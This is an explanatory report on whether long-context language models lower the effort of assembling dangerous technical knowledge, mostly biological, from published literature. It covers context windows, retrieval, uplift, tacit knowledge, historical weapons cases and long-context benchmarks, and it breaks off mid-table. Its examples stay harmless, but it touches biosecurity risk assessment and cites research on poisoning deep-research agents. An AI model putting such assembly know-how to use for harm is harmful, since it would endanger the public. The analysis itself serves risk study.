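# Do long-context language models make dangerous technical knowledge easier to extract from large bodies of literature?

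## How language models read large document sets, and what easier access means

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue text and answer questions. Early chatbots took in a few pages at a time, while the leading models of 2026 take in several books at once. Lawyers use them to load case files, and chemists to load a few dozen papers, and get back a summary, a comparison or a list of instructions.

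This is mostly a convenience, but it also affects security. Some published science could help a person do serious harm, and much of it is scattered across specialist journals, theses and textbooks. Someone who wants to use it has to find it, understand it and work out which of several conflicting accounts to trust. If that work has kept some people from succeeding, a program that does it for them removes part of the obstacle. How much it removes, and for whom, is an empirical question, and most of the research on it concerns biology. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, noted in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every safety framework released by a leading AI developer by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

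### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which may be characters, pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The ratio varies with the language and with the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. When Anthropic changed tokenizers with Claude Opus 4.7, it warned customers that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words with the new tokenizer, compared with about 750,000 with the old one.

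The context window is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, calls it the model's "working memory". It has to hold the question, the documents, any search results, the earlier conversation, and the answer, including any reasoning the model writes out first. A long-context model has a window that holds many documents, typically hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Such windows became common only recently. AI Central's *The million token models*, a newsletter article, traces the growth from 2023, when GPT-4 passed 32,000 tokens, to early 2026, when five leading models reached a million within one quarter.

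### How much literature fits

Take a reading list of 300 papers and five textbooks on one technical subject. At about 10,000 tokens a paper (7,500 words) and 400,000 a textbook (300,000 words), it comes to

300 × 10,000 + 5 × 400,000 = 5,000,000 tokens,

or 3.75 million words.

The assumed length of a paper matters most, because the estimate multiplies it by 300. The training data of an open model provide a rough check. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.3 million science PDFs longer than 8,000 tokens, totaling 640 billion tokens. Of these, 4.5 million are longer than 32,000 tokens and account for 380 billion. The remaining 17.8 million, between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens long, average about 14,600. The count excludes documents shorter than 8,000 tokens, so the average for ordinary papers is probably lower, and 10,000 looks like a reasonable round number. At 14,600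 tokens a paper, the reading list would total 6.4 million tokens. A tokenizer that produces 1.35 times as many tokens would raise the original 5 million to 6.75 million.

None of the main commercial models of late 2026 can hold that much. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The model's answer must also fit in the window, which leaves less room for documents. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000; the other 128,000 are for the model's output. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that Gemini 4 Neon's million tokens also cover input and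 output combined.

A few companies advertise much larger context windows. In July 2026, the startup Refiant launched Protea, a suite with a 10-million-token window that the company says is among the largest ever offered publicly (SiliconANGLE, *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model*, 2026). Meta also claims 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central reports that its recall got worse past one million in independent testing. At the advertised sizes, the whole reading list fits into the largest windows, but a model may not use it well because accuracy tends to fall as the input grows.

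| Collection | Tokens | Tokens at 1.35 times the count | In a one-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 papers | 600,000 | 810,000 | Fits whole |
| 2 textbooks | 800,000 | 1,080,000 | Fits whole on some models |
| 300 papers | 3,000,000 | 4,050,000 | Needs retrieval or staged summaries |
| 300 papers and 5 textbooks | 5,000,000 | 6,750,000 | Needs retrieval or staged summaries |

In late 2026, a long-context model can therefore read roughly 90 papers or two textbooks at once, somewhat less with the newer tokenizers. The papers on a narrow question often fit within that limit, but the literature of a whole subfield is much too large. If only 40 papers in a collection of 300 matter for a given task, and someone can identify them, those 40 fit.

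### Three ways of handling a collection

The simplest way for a language model to read a large document set is to load all of it into the context window. The model can then connect any passage with any other, and nothing has been filtered out. The user needs to already have the documents, and they all need to fit in the window.

Retrieval means searching a collection and giving the model only the passages that seem relevant. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a program called a retriever converts the question and the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning. The retriever returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and the language model writes its answer from them. Cutting the 5 million tokens into passages of 500 tokens each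 would make 10,000 passages, and a retriever that returns the best 20 would give the model 10,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the collection. This works well when the answer is in a few passages that resemble the question, but badly when a passage's importance is clear only after reading another one, such as a correction in a later paper that never mentions the topic by the expected name.

The third way is to work in stages. The model summarises one portion at a time, then reads all its summaries together. If each paper shrinks to 500 tokens and each textbook to 10,000, the reading list comes down to 200,000 tokens, which fits easily. But the model then answers without 96% of the text, and it can't recover details it left out of the summaries because they looked minor. OpenAI recommends dividing or summarising inputs that are too large, and Anthropic offers a feature called compaction, which automatically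 summarises the earlier parts of a long conversation on its servers. Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it does point to a limit of the arithmetic above. The window caps how much a model can consider at once, and a model that takes notes can work through far more text than that.

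A deep research agent is a model that plans searches, reads many sources in turn and writes a report from them. STORM, an open system that Zhang and colleagues describe, generates a varied set of queries, collects sources, arranges them in an outline and writes a report with citations, storing its interim findings as it goes. Ordinary retrieval usually searches a fixed collection once, whereas an agent searches the live web repeatedly, so the user does not need a collection or even a clear idea of what one should contain.

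These methods differ little in cost. At the prices in Anthropic's *Models overview*, reading 5 million tokens once costs $40 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $20 with Claude Opus 5.5. Writing 200,000 tokens of summaries with Opus 5.5 adds $4, and more if the model reasons at length before each one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, could read the same text in portions of under 100,000 tokens for about 50 cents, not counting its output.

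### What the model already holds, and what it does with a text

A model can also answer without any documents. Its training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions, and it retains much of their content. Testers therefore distinguish closed-book tests, in which the model relies only on what it learned in training, from open-book tests, in which they supply the relevant document. If the closed-book answer is just as good, the long context window has added nothing. The window should matter most for facts that training missed or covered thinly, such as results in a single obscure paper or anything later than the model's knowledge cutoff (April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra).

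The other distinction concerns what comes out. A summary reports what documents contain. Distillation here means reducing many documents to the few claims and steps that a task needs. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for training a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is unrelated.)

Cold-brew coffee offers a harmless example of both. Three imaginary papers describe how to make it. The method in the first is to steep 100 grams of coarse grounds in a litre of water for 12 hours at 20 °C. The method in the second is to steep one part coffee in eight parts water by weight for 20 hours in a refrigerator at 4 °C. The third paper gives no quantities and refers to the first for its method, but its experimenters found that medium grounds clogged the filter and that the drink turned bitter after 16 hours at room temperature.

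Without access to the papers, a model would produce a decent recipe, because coffee recipes are common in its training text. If only the third paper contained both the clogged filter and the 16-hour limit, the model would be unlikely to produce them together without reading that paper.

A model given all three papers might summarize them by saying that the experimenters steeped ground coffee in cold water for 12 to 20 hours, at different strengths and temperatures, and that long steeping at room temperature caused bitterness. This is accurate, but nobody could brew from it. The distilled version is a procedure: weigh out 100 grams of coarse grounds, add a litre of water at 20 °C, wait 12 hours, and filter. To produce it, the model has to convert the second paper's ratio into 125 grams per litre, notice that the longer time belongs with the lower temperature, trace the third paper's quantities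 back to the first, and settle on one version. It can also fail in a new way, by combining the first paper's 12 hours with the second paper's refrigeration. No paper supports that combination, even though each detail comes from one of them. The coffee would be weak, and a beginner wouldn't know why.

An answer is actionable when it is complete and correct enough for its intended reader to act on. The four-step recipe is actionable for anyone who has worked in a café, but someone who has never ground coffee may not know what "coarse" looks like, and a written description can only partly help. Recognizing a coarse grind takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice or from other practitioners and never fully write down. Anthropic notes that in laboratories this includes visual cues to the timing of a reaction and undocumented parts of a procedure.

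### The stages of access

"Access" to technical knowledge involves at least six tasks: finding documents that might matter, selecting those that do, reading them, reconciling them where they disagree, checking that the result is right, and carrying it out. Assembly effort is the time and skill the first five tasks take when the information is public but scattered. Carrying out the result is a different kind of work and requires most of the tacit knowledge, though checking requires some too.

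The three ways of handling a collection save the user different work. When the whole collection is loaded into the model, the model reads it and does much of the work of reconciling the sources, but the user must still find the documents. Retrieval selects material from a collection that someone else has built. A deep research agent also finds the documents, within what it can reach online. Help with reconciling sources may matter most to beginners, who can easily open web pages but cannot tell which are wrong. Anthropic cites this as one of its reasons for concern, because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and a capable enough model could guide a person to the reliable part.

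Checking a model's answer remains difficult. The model can compare its answer with the sources, and an agent can supply citations, but a person who could not have reconciled the papers is also poorly placed to notice when the model has reconciled them wrongly. Faster reading therefore does not shorten the whole process by the same factor, and a wrong recipe presented confidently may lengthen it.

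### Uplift depends on the comparison and on the person

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone:

uplift = result with the model − result with the alternative.

The result might be a score, a success rate or the hours saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice writes a plan for restoring a pendulum clock and judges mark it out of 100. The novice scores 30 with a search engine, 45 with a good textbook, 60 with a language model and 80 with a clockmaker on the telephone. The model's uplift is then 30 points compared with the search engine, 15 compared with the textbook and minus 20 compared with the clockmaker. An uplift figure is therefore close to meaningless without the alternative it was measured against.

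Researchers use different comparisons to measure easier access. Anthropic compared Claude with specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In separate planning trials, it compared people who had Claude and the internet with people who had only the internet, because it considered the internet the most accessible alternative. A model can beat specialists on a test and still add little to what people manage with a search engine, if the task was easy to look up or if they cannot use the answers. What the internet offers also changes over time. By November 2026, a Gemini 4 model was the default in Google Search's AI Mode, according to TecAdmin, so a comparison group with "only a search engine" may also have a language model unless the experimenters block it.

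Uplift depends as much on who uses the model as on what they would use instead. A novice is someone with at most a basic scientific education and no practice in the field; Anthropic has worried in particular about people with "basic STEM backgrounds". Novices have the most to gain from help with selecting and reconciling information, but they are the least able to check the results. A trained scientist already reads the literature and spots implausible values. If a professional clockmaker scores 85 with a search engine and 88 with the model, the uplift is 3 points, partly because there was little room above 85. Scientists may gain more when they move into a neighbouring field, where they can judge a method but do not know the literature. An organised group with money, time and several members can divide the reading or recruit someone who has done it. A model may not improve the group's plan,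 but may let the group finish it sooner or with fewer people. A test that records only scores would then show no uplift.

Net-new risk is the danger that an answer adds beyond what its reader could readily have found and put together. An answer may therefore be dangerous even if everything in it is already public. A model that repeats an encyclopedia entry adds almost nothing for anybody, but a correct distillation of 300 published papers might add a great deal for a novice and next to nothing for a group that already has a specialist. An experimenter could attribute that addition to the model's reading of the papers only if the same people did better with the model and the papers than with the model alone.

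## Whether the effort of gathering published knowledge protects anyone

Easier reading matters for security only if hard reading used to stop somebody. The case for worry has four steps:

1. Knowledge that could help someone do serious harm sits in public sources, scattered across many of them.
2. Gathering it takes time and skill, and few people who want to do harm have enough of both.
3. Language models cut the time and skill required.
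4. So more people who want to do harm can reach the knowledge.

Experiments with models mostly test whether models reduce the effort of gathering published knowledge. But if that effort was never much of an obstacle, reducing it changes little, however well the models read. The argument also covers only whether people can obtain the knowledge, and using it takes more than that.

Few dispute that the knowledge is public and scattered, at least in biology. Biologists post papers on servers such as bioRxiv before journals have reviewed them. According to *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), this fast, unrestricted publication has helped collaboration but also lowered the barrier to "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve beneficial or harmful purposes. In nuclear physics, by contrast, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information on nuclear weapons "restricted data" until officials declassified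 it, as researchers point out in BioPharma-Reporter's *Transparency versus security* (2022).

There is less evidence that gathering published knowledge takes much effort. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that most outsiders can't decipher the jargon-heavy literature, and that this barrier, official approvals and specialised training have kept the number of capable people small. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the published evidence, cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Both accounts combine the difficulty of the reading with laboratory training and access to supplies, so we can't tell from them how many people the reading alone would have stopped.

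### Harm that lies in the combination

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a potent idea, which can add risk even when the idea is already in print. Bostrom argues that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding out which would work best. Anything that narrows the search helps the adversary, including a worried public discussion of where a country is most vulnerable.

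One of Bostrom's examples is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be home. Suppose the cleaner knows where the money is and the neighbour knows the travel dates. Neither fact is much use without the other, and a burglar who has to talk to everyone in the street to get both may not bother. Assembly effort is the work of having all those conversations. However, Bostrom was cataloguing possible harms and expressly left open how common or serious they are.

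Medicine offers better evidence that combining public documents can produce something new. In two 1986 papers, one of them titled *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, the information scientist Don Swanson described two bodies of research that hardly cited each other. One reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson combined these findings, all of which had been in print for years, and suggested that fish oil might help. A small clinical trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

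The obstacle was partly the number of comparisons. A collection of 300 papers contains 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. No reader compares them all, but a model with the whole collection in its context window could. Swanson, however, was a specialist in searching literature, and his search produced a hypothesis that doctors still had to test on patients, which is far from a working procedure.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows U.S. officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the items do not reveal separately and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. The rule covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not stop a private reader from combining journal articles. It is evidence that officials have long thought combining information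 can reveal something worth protecting, though officials are known to classify too much.

If the danger lies in combining documents, controls on single documents have limited reach. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this problem in model training. A developer can leave a particular paper out of the training data and retrain the model, but can't do the same with a general pattern the model learned across many documents, because no single document contains it.

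### Two nuclear episodes and a cult

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how well secrecy protected nuclear weapon design. The laboratory asked three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. They had some computing support, and laboratory staff supplied results for tests that the team specified but could not run. The project ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work spread over two and a half years. The summary report is heavily redacted, but the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible.

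So the public record was enough for people with that training. Three person-years is about 6,000 hours, which would deter most individuals but is very little for a government. Much of that time must have gone into calculation and design, so it is unclear how long the reading itself took. Nobody had to obtain nuclear material or build anything, either. The experiment suggests that the effort of gathering published knowledge offers little protection against a state with a few good physicists, but it provides no evidence about anyone else.

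The *Progressive* case involved a much less qualified reader. Howard Morland, a journalist with a few undergraduate science courses, spent months reading public documents, conducting interviews and touring weapons plants to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing his article. The government argued that the article was dangerous partly because it combined concepts that nobody had published together. The judge accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. That September a newspaper printed a letter with similar content, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

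Morland's work shows that a persistent outsider could assemble a good deal of information but would have trouble checking it. He could test his account only against other people's, and he published a correction the following month. An outsider who wanted to build a bomb would have had the same difficulty, and mistakes would have mattered more. The judge feared that the article would save time for an organisation that already had engineers, rather than that it would turn amateurs into bomb-makers.

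The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had most of what amateurs lack: a great deal of money, members with graduate training in the relevant sciences, and several years to read. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* estimates that it could have killed hundreds had the original plan worked. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told the magazine that the group had not worked out how and where to carry out the release.

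Sceptics take Aum as proof that access to literature was never what held such groups back, because a group with trained staff and ample time still failed, and easier reading would not have changed that. This seems right about the biological programme. It is less clear for the subway attack, where poor planning was part of what went wrong, since a model can give advice on planning. Transformer itself raises that possibility. Aum also had problems that no document would have solved, such as interruptions. The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the threat of detection by police or inspectors has led covert programmes, including Aum's, to stop work, move equipment and sometimes destroy their own records.

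History is also hard to use here more generally, because it leaves out the people whom the effort of gathering knowledge would have stopped. People who tried and failed may leave court records and interviews, but those who looked at a pile of papers, understood a tenth of it and gave up leave no record. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether knowledge or something else is the actual barrier.

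Attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and the holders almost never attack anyone. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that the people who understand these risks best mostly work in laboratories and government and don't write about them. Advocacy groups fill the gap, and they have incentives to dwell on the worst case. If hardly anyone wants to do this kind of harm, the effort of gathering published knowledge protects against only a few people. That lowers the estimated risk, but the protection still matters because a single successful attack could do great harm.

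### What the papers leave out

The most serious objection to the argument is that the knowledge people need is not in the literature. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who named tacit knowledge, said that we know more than we can tell. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, quotes a researcher on how this applies in the laboratory: "The really good people sometimes don't know why they're that good." They have forgotten the many times they did a step differently and it failed.

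The best-known evidence for the idea comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the early 1970s followed laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published descriptions alone; those that succeeded had personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* cites his later work on published measurements that other scientists struggled to repeat, and describes journal articles as sanitised accounts written after the event. One of Collins's interviewees thought that a paper only shows that its authors did the work and never contains enough for a reader to repeat it.

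Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended this to nuclear weapons in 1995. Drawing on interviews with weapons designers, they argued that the craft depends so much on judgment passed from one designer to another that it could die out if a generation stopped practising. Soviet physicists had detailed intelligence about the American bomb and British physicists had worked on it, but both still needed years to make their own. This complicates the Livermore result, because the three beginners there produced a credible design only on paper.

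*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives the fullest account for biology. A Soviet institute designed two weapons and sent detailed protocols and samples to the production plants, but the plants' staff could not produce the weapons from these alone. One plant took five years to achieve production. The gaps in knowledge closed only when a team from the institute came to work alongside the staff. Adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, conditions and expertise took three additional years of experiment, and the result differed from the original.

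She also argues that tacit knowledge is more than a set of unwritten tips. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may be unaware of what they do right. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Covert groups are poorly equipped to build any of this because they usually start with little expertise, and organising to avoid detection hinders learning. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says analysts influenced by nuclear thinking often wrongly conclude that the weapon must be easy to make because anyone can buy the technology. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring and not "from reading the entire internet".

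SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, strongly disagrees, and titled one of its replies "The myth of the tacit knowledge barrier". Donoughe makes a more careful case in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group. He reports that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how far they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into legible form. He concludes that expert tacit knowledge matters less than many think, but says it is still an open empirical question how much of it is irreducible. He gives no figures, so readers have to take the finding on trust for now.

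SecureBio's main published evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer that the result surprised his team. He suggested that people may call this knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many disparate pieces of information in mind without tying them to years of experience, whereas a model can hold them.

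If Götting is right, part of what looks like skill gained through practice is a collection of facts gathered over a career. An expert at the bench would be drawing on hundreds of small facts, many of them published somewhere, much as a reader of 300 papers draws on those papers. Long-context reading would then matter more than the sceptics allow. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* lists both "connecting disparate pieces of information" and hard-to-find tacit knowledge among the things scientific work relies on. On Götting's account, the two overlap.

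Revill and Jefferson argued before the present models existed that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) discusses the work of Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation, who doubt that tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier at all and point to people without formal training who have carried out complex technical tasks. These cases are real, but analysts heard about them because they succeeded.

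The two sides are partly talking about different things. Written tests can only cover knowledge that someone has managed to write down. High scores on them are good evidence that troubleshooting is easier to put into words than Collins's laser-builders would have guessed. But the tests don't measure what the question-writers couldn't express, such as manual skill, the ability to recognise that a culture looks wrong before being able to say why, and the shared competence of a team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that written instructions can contain critical errors that a person without the background can't see. In the one large laboratory trial so far, novices with mid-2025 models did no better at the core tasks than novices with the internet. Better models may change that result, but for now it favours the sceptics on physical work, while the written tests favour SecureBio on how much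 of an expert's knowledge can be put into words.

### Anyone can search

Another objection is that a model adds nothing, because people can search the same literature themselves. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, quoted by Peppin and colleagues, concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they provided no new information beyond what was already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues treat the comparison with the internet as the key test of the threat, and they found no study making that comparison that showed a statistically significant gain. Those studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the evidence is old, but the logic of the objection doesn't depend on the models' age.

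The objection works well against a crude version of the worry, in which a chatbot hands out secrets, but much less well against the claim about effort. A search engine returns a list of documents, and the person still has to read them and decide which one to believe when two disagree. In Swanson's case, anybody could have looked up fish oil or Raynaud's syndrome, but for years nobody had a reason to look up both. Götting told Transformer there was a "pretty stark" difference between typing a question and getting the information synthesised, and trying and probably failing to search for the pieces.

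The objection becomes stronger again where experts have already read the papers, sorted out the contradictions and written textbooks, review articles or course notes. If a subject has a good recent review, a model that reads 300 papers mostly duplicates a document the person could have downloaded. Without such a review, the person has no easy substitute for the model's reading.

### What a saving in reading time is worth

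The part of a task that a model doesn't speed up limits how much time the model can save overall, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an amateur wants to restore an unusual pendulum clock from the published literature. Screening the sources takes 8 hours, reading them 150, reconciling them 40, and checking the resulting plan 60, for a total of 258. If a model cuts the first three steps by 90%, from 198 hours to about 20, but doesn't shorten the checking, the total falls to about 80 hours, which is 3.2 times faster. Even if the model did the first three steps instantly, the 60 hours of checking would limit the speedup to 4.3 times.

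The amateur now has a plan but no skill. If gaining that skill takes 500 hours of practice at the bench, which the model does not shorten, the total is 758 hours without the model and 580 with it. The model still saves about 178 hours, but the work now takes only 1.3 times as long without it.

Errors reduce it further. Let R stand for the hours of screening, reading and reconciling, C for checking and P for practice. If the model cuts R by a share c and multiplies the checking by a factor k, then

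saving = (R + C + P) / ((1 − c)R + kC + P).

A model that produces fluent but unreliable plans might double the checking time (k = 2), which would reduce the saving on desk work from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold. If checking takes about four times its original length, the saving disappears, whether or not practice time is counted. An error that the checking misses adds time at the bench. If following a wrong detail lengthens the practice from 500 hours to 678, the amateur loses all the time the model saved.

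| Invented case | Hours without a model | Hours with a model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work only | 258 | 80 | 3.2-fold |
| Desk work, checking takes twice as long | 258 | 140 | 1.8-fold |
| Desk work and practice | 758 | 580 | 1.3-fold |
| Desk work and practice, checking takes twice as long | 758 | 640 | 1.2-fold |
| Desk work and practice, with 200 practice hours also cut by 90% | 758 | 400 | 1.9-fold |

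The last row shows Götting's view in numbers. If 200 of the 500 hours of practice are spent picking up facts that a model could supply, the saving rises to 1.9-fold. The dispute over tacit knowledge is therefore largely about how many of those 500 hours go to learning such facts, and nobody has good data on that for any dangerous task.

The argument was about how many people can reach the knowledge, which the number of hours saved doesn't measure. Suppose that of 100 people who would like to restore such a clock, 5 would put in 258 hours and 30 would put in 80. A 3.2-fold saving then produces six times as many finished plans. If 2 of the 100 would put in 758 hours and 3 would put in 580, the model adds one restored clock. The effect of a saving depends on how many people are close enough to the threshold for it to carry them over, so a modest saving can matter more than a large one.

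Considering the odds of success gives a somewhat different picture. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera considers a project of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is below 1%, and she argues that it stays extremely low even with help on some of the steps. That's true for any one person. But raising a single step from 50% to 90% raises the total from 0.8% to 1.4%, so over a large enough number of attempts, nearly twice as many would succeed. The proportional increase is the same however hard the other six steps are. Her calculation also allows only one try at each step. Someone who can repeat a failed step loses time instead, which leads back to the hours in the table.

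How much the model helps depends as much on the person as on the task. A trained clockmaker working on the same clock needs 54 hours for screening, reading and reconciling, 20 for checking and 50 at the bench. The model saves the clockmaker about 49 hours, far fewer than it saves the amateur, but it cuts the whole job from 124 hours to 75, a 1.6-fold speedup against the amateur's 1.3. Skilled people gain more in proportion because they have already done the practice, and they are also more likely to catch the errors. This fits the view of most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer, who said they worry more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

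The effort of gathering published knowledge weighs most on novices, whom a lack of practice would mostly stop anyway. Skilled people save time when gathering is easier, but the reading probably wasn't what held them back. This is a problem for the view that the effort is a safeguard. RAND researchers make a similar distinction in a 2026 report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. They say limits on information or materials might thwart individuals with few resources, while well-resourced groups may be immune to them. Easier gathering could make the difference for people somewhere in between, such as a scientist moving into a neighbouring field or a small group with practical skill but no specialist.

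Most of this does not apply to purely digital tasks. Suppose someone wants a program to convert files from an obsolete format, and the documentation is scattered over old manuals and forum posts. There is no laboratory work, so P is close to zero. Checking also takes less time, because the model can run the program on sample files, see what fails and correct it. If that cuts the 60 hours of checking by 90%, like everything else, the total falls from 258 hours to 26. Tests catch only the faults they test for, and some digital work depends on access to particular systems. Still, a wrong answer sets the work back by minutes, rather than the weeks it can take in a laboratory, and the user may not need to understand the manuals at all.

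## Tests of how well models use very long inputs

The estimates of saved hours assume that a model reads 300 papers about as reliably as it reads one. Developers lengthen a model's context window by changing how it encodes the position of each token and then training it for a while on long texts. After that, the model can accept a million tokens and write a fluent answer without having used all of the text. Developers may also test a model only on inputs shorter than the advertised length. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a new model whose training includes a stage at 256,000 tokens. Its developers tested it only up to 128,000 tokens, and they caution that the scores don't establish how it performs beyond that.

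Part of the difficulty is competition between passages. For each word it writes, a model assigns every token in its input a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose a single relevant token scores s points higher than n − 1 irrelevant ones. Its weight is then

e^s / (e^s + n − 1).

With s = 12, the relevant token gets 94% of the weight in an input of 10,000 tokens and 14% in an input of a million. This is only a sketch, because real models compute many sets of these weights and can learn to produce sharper scores. But it explains why adding irrelevant papers can make an answer worse even though the relevant paper is still in the input.

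### From finding a fact to settling a contradiction

If a model is given fifty years of a village newsletter, the easiest questions are those answered in a single sentence, such as what colour the committee painted the hall door in 1988. Nearly all early long-input tests asked this kind of question. The tester planted an odd fact in unrelated text and asked the model for it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models up to 30 passages, only one of which held the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models did best when it came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse than it did with no passages at all.

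That often-quoted result describes models from 2023. *SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) describes planted-fact tests as largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to 100% for the tests to tell them apart. Finding a fact stayed hard for longer when the question and the text shared no words. *NoLiMa* (2025) used such questions, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on short inputs to 70% at 32,000 tokens.

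Harder questions require a model to connect several facts. To find who grew the prize marrow of 1993, for example, a model might need one document that says the marrow came from plot 12, another from years earlier that says the treasurer took over plot 12, and a third that names the treasurer. RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, tests models on chains like this, as well as on planted facts and simple counting, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They tested 17 models with advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half still performed acceptably at that length. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls RULER largely saturated for frontier models.

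Counting and combining facts are harder still. To count the cricket matches stopped by rain, the model has to find every one, including a match whose report implies rain only by mentioning wet umpires. Small error rates compound quickly. If an answer depends on 40 facts and the model has an independent 96% chance of getting each one right, it gets all 40 right in 0.96^40, or about 20%, of attempts. At 99.9% per fact, it gets all 40 right in about 96% of attempts.

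Long inputs can also contain contradictions, which a model has to find and reconcile. Suppose a town newsletter from May 1974 says a footbridge has opened, a 1975 issue says it opened in June, and the builder's 1981 obituary mentions that walkers were crossing a month before the mayor cut the ribbon. A model that finds only one of these gives a confident answer that is half right. Fewer tests cover contradictions than any of the easier tasks. *WikiContradict* (Hou et al., 2024) gave models pairs of short, conflicting Wikipedia passages, and the models often failed to report the conflict. Those inputs were far shorter than a collection of 300 papers.

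### Scores in 2026

Developers mostly report a test called MRCR, for multi-round coreference resolution. In OpenAI's version, the model reads a long artificial conversation containing up to eight identical requests, such as for a poem about otters, and must reproduce the reply to a specific one, such as the sixth. To do this, it has to find the poems and keep track of their order.

All the figures below come from the developers, some through other outlets. Research & Development World took the Gemini 3 Pro scores from Google's evaluation card. CodingFleet, a company blog, reproduces OpenAI's table for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and All Things How gives the Claude scores. The developers don't all measure at exactly the same lengths, so small differences between rows mean little.

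| Model | 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 256,000 to 512,000 | 512,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | – | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
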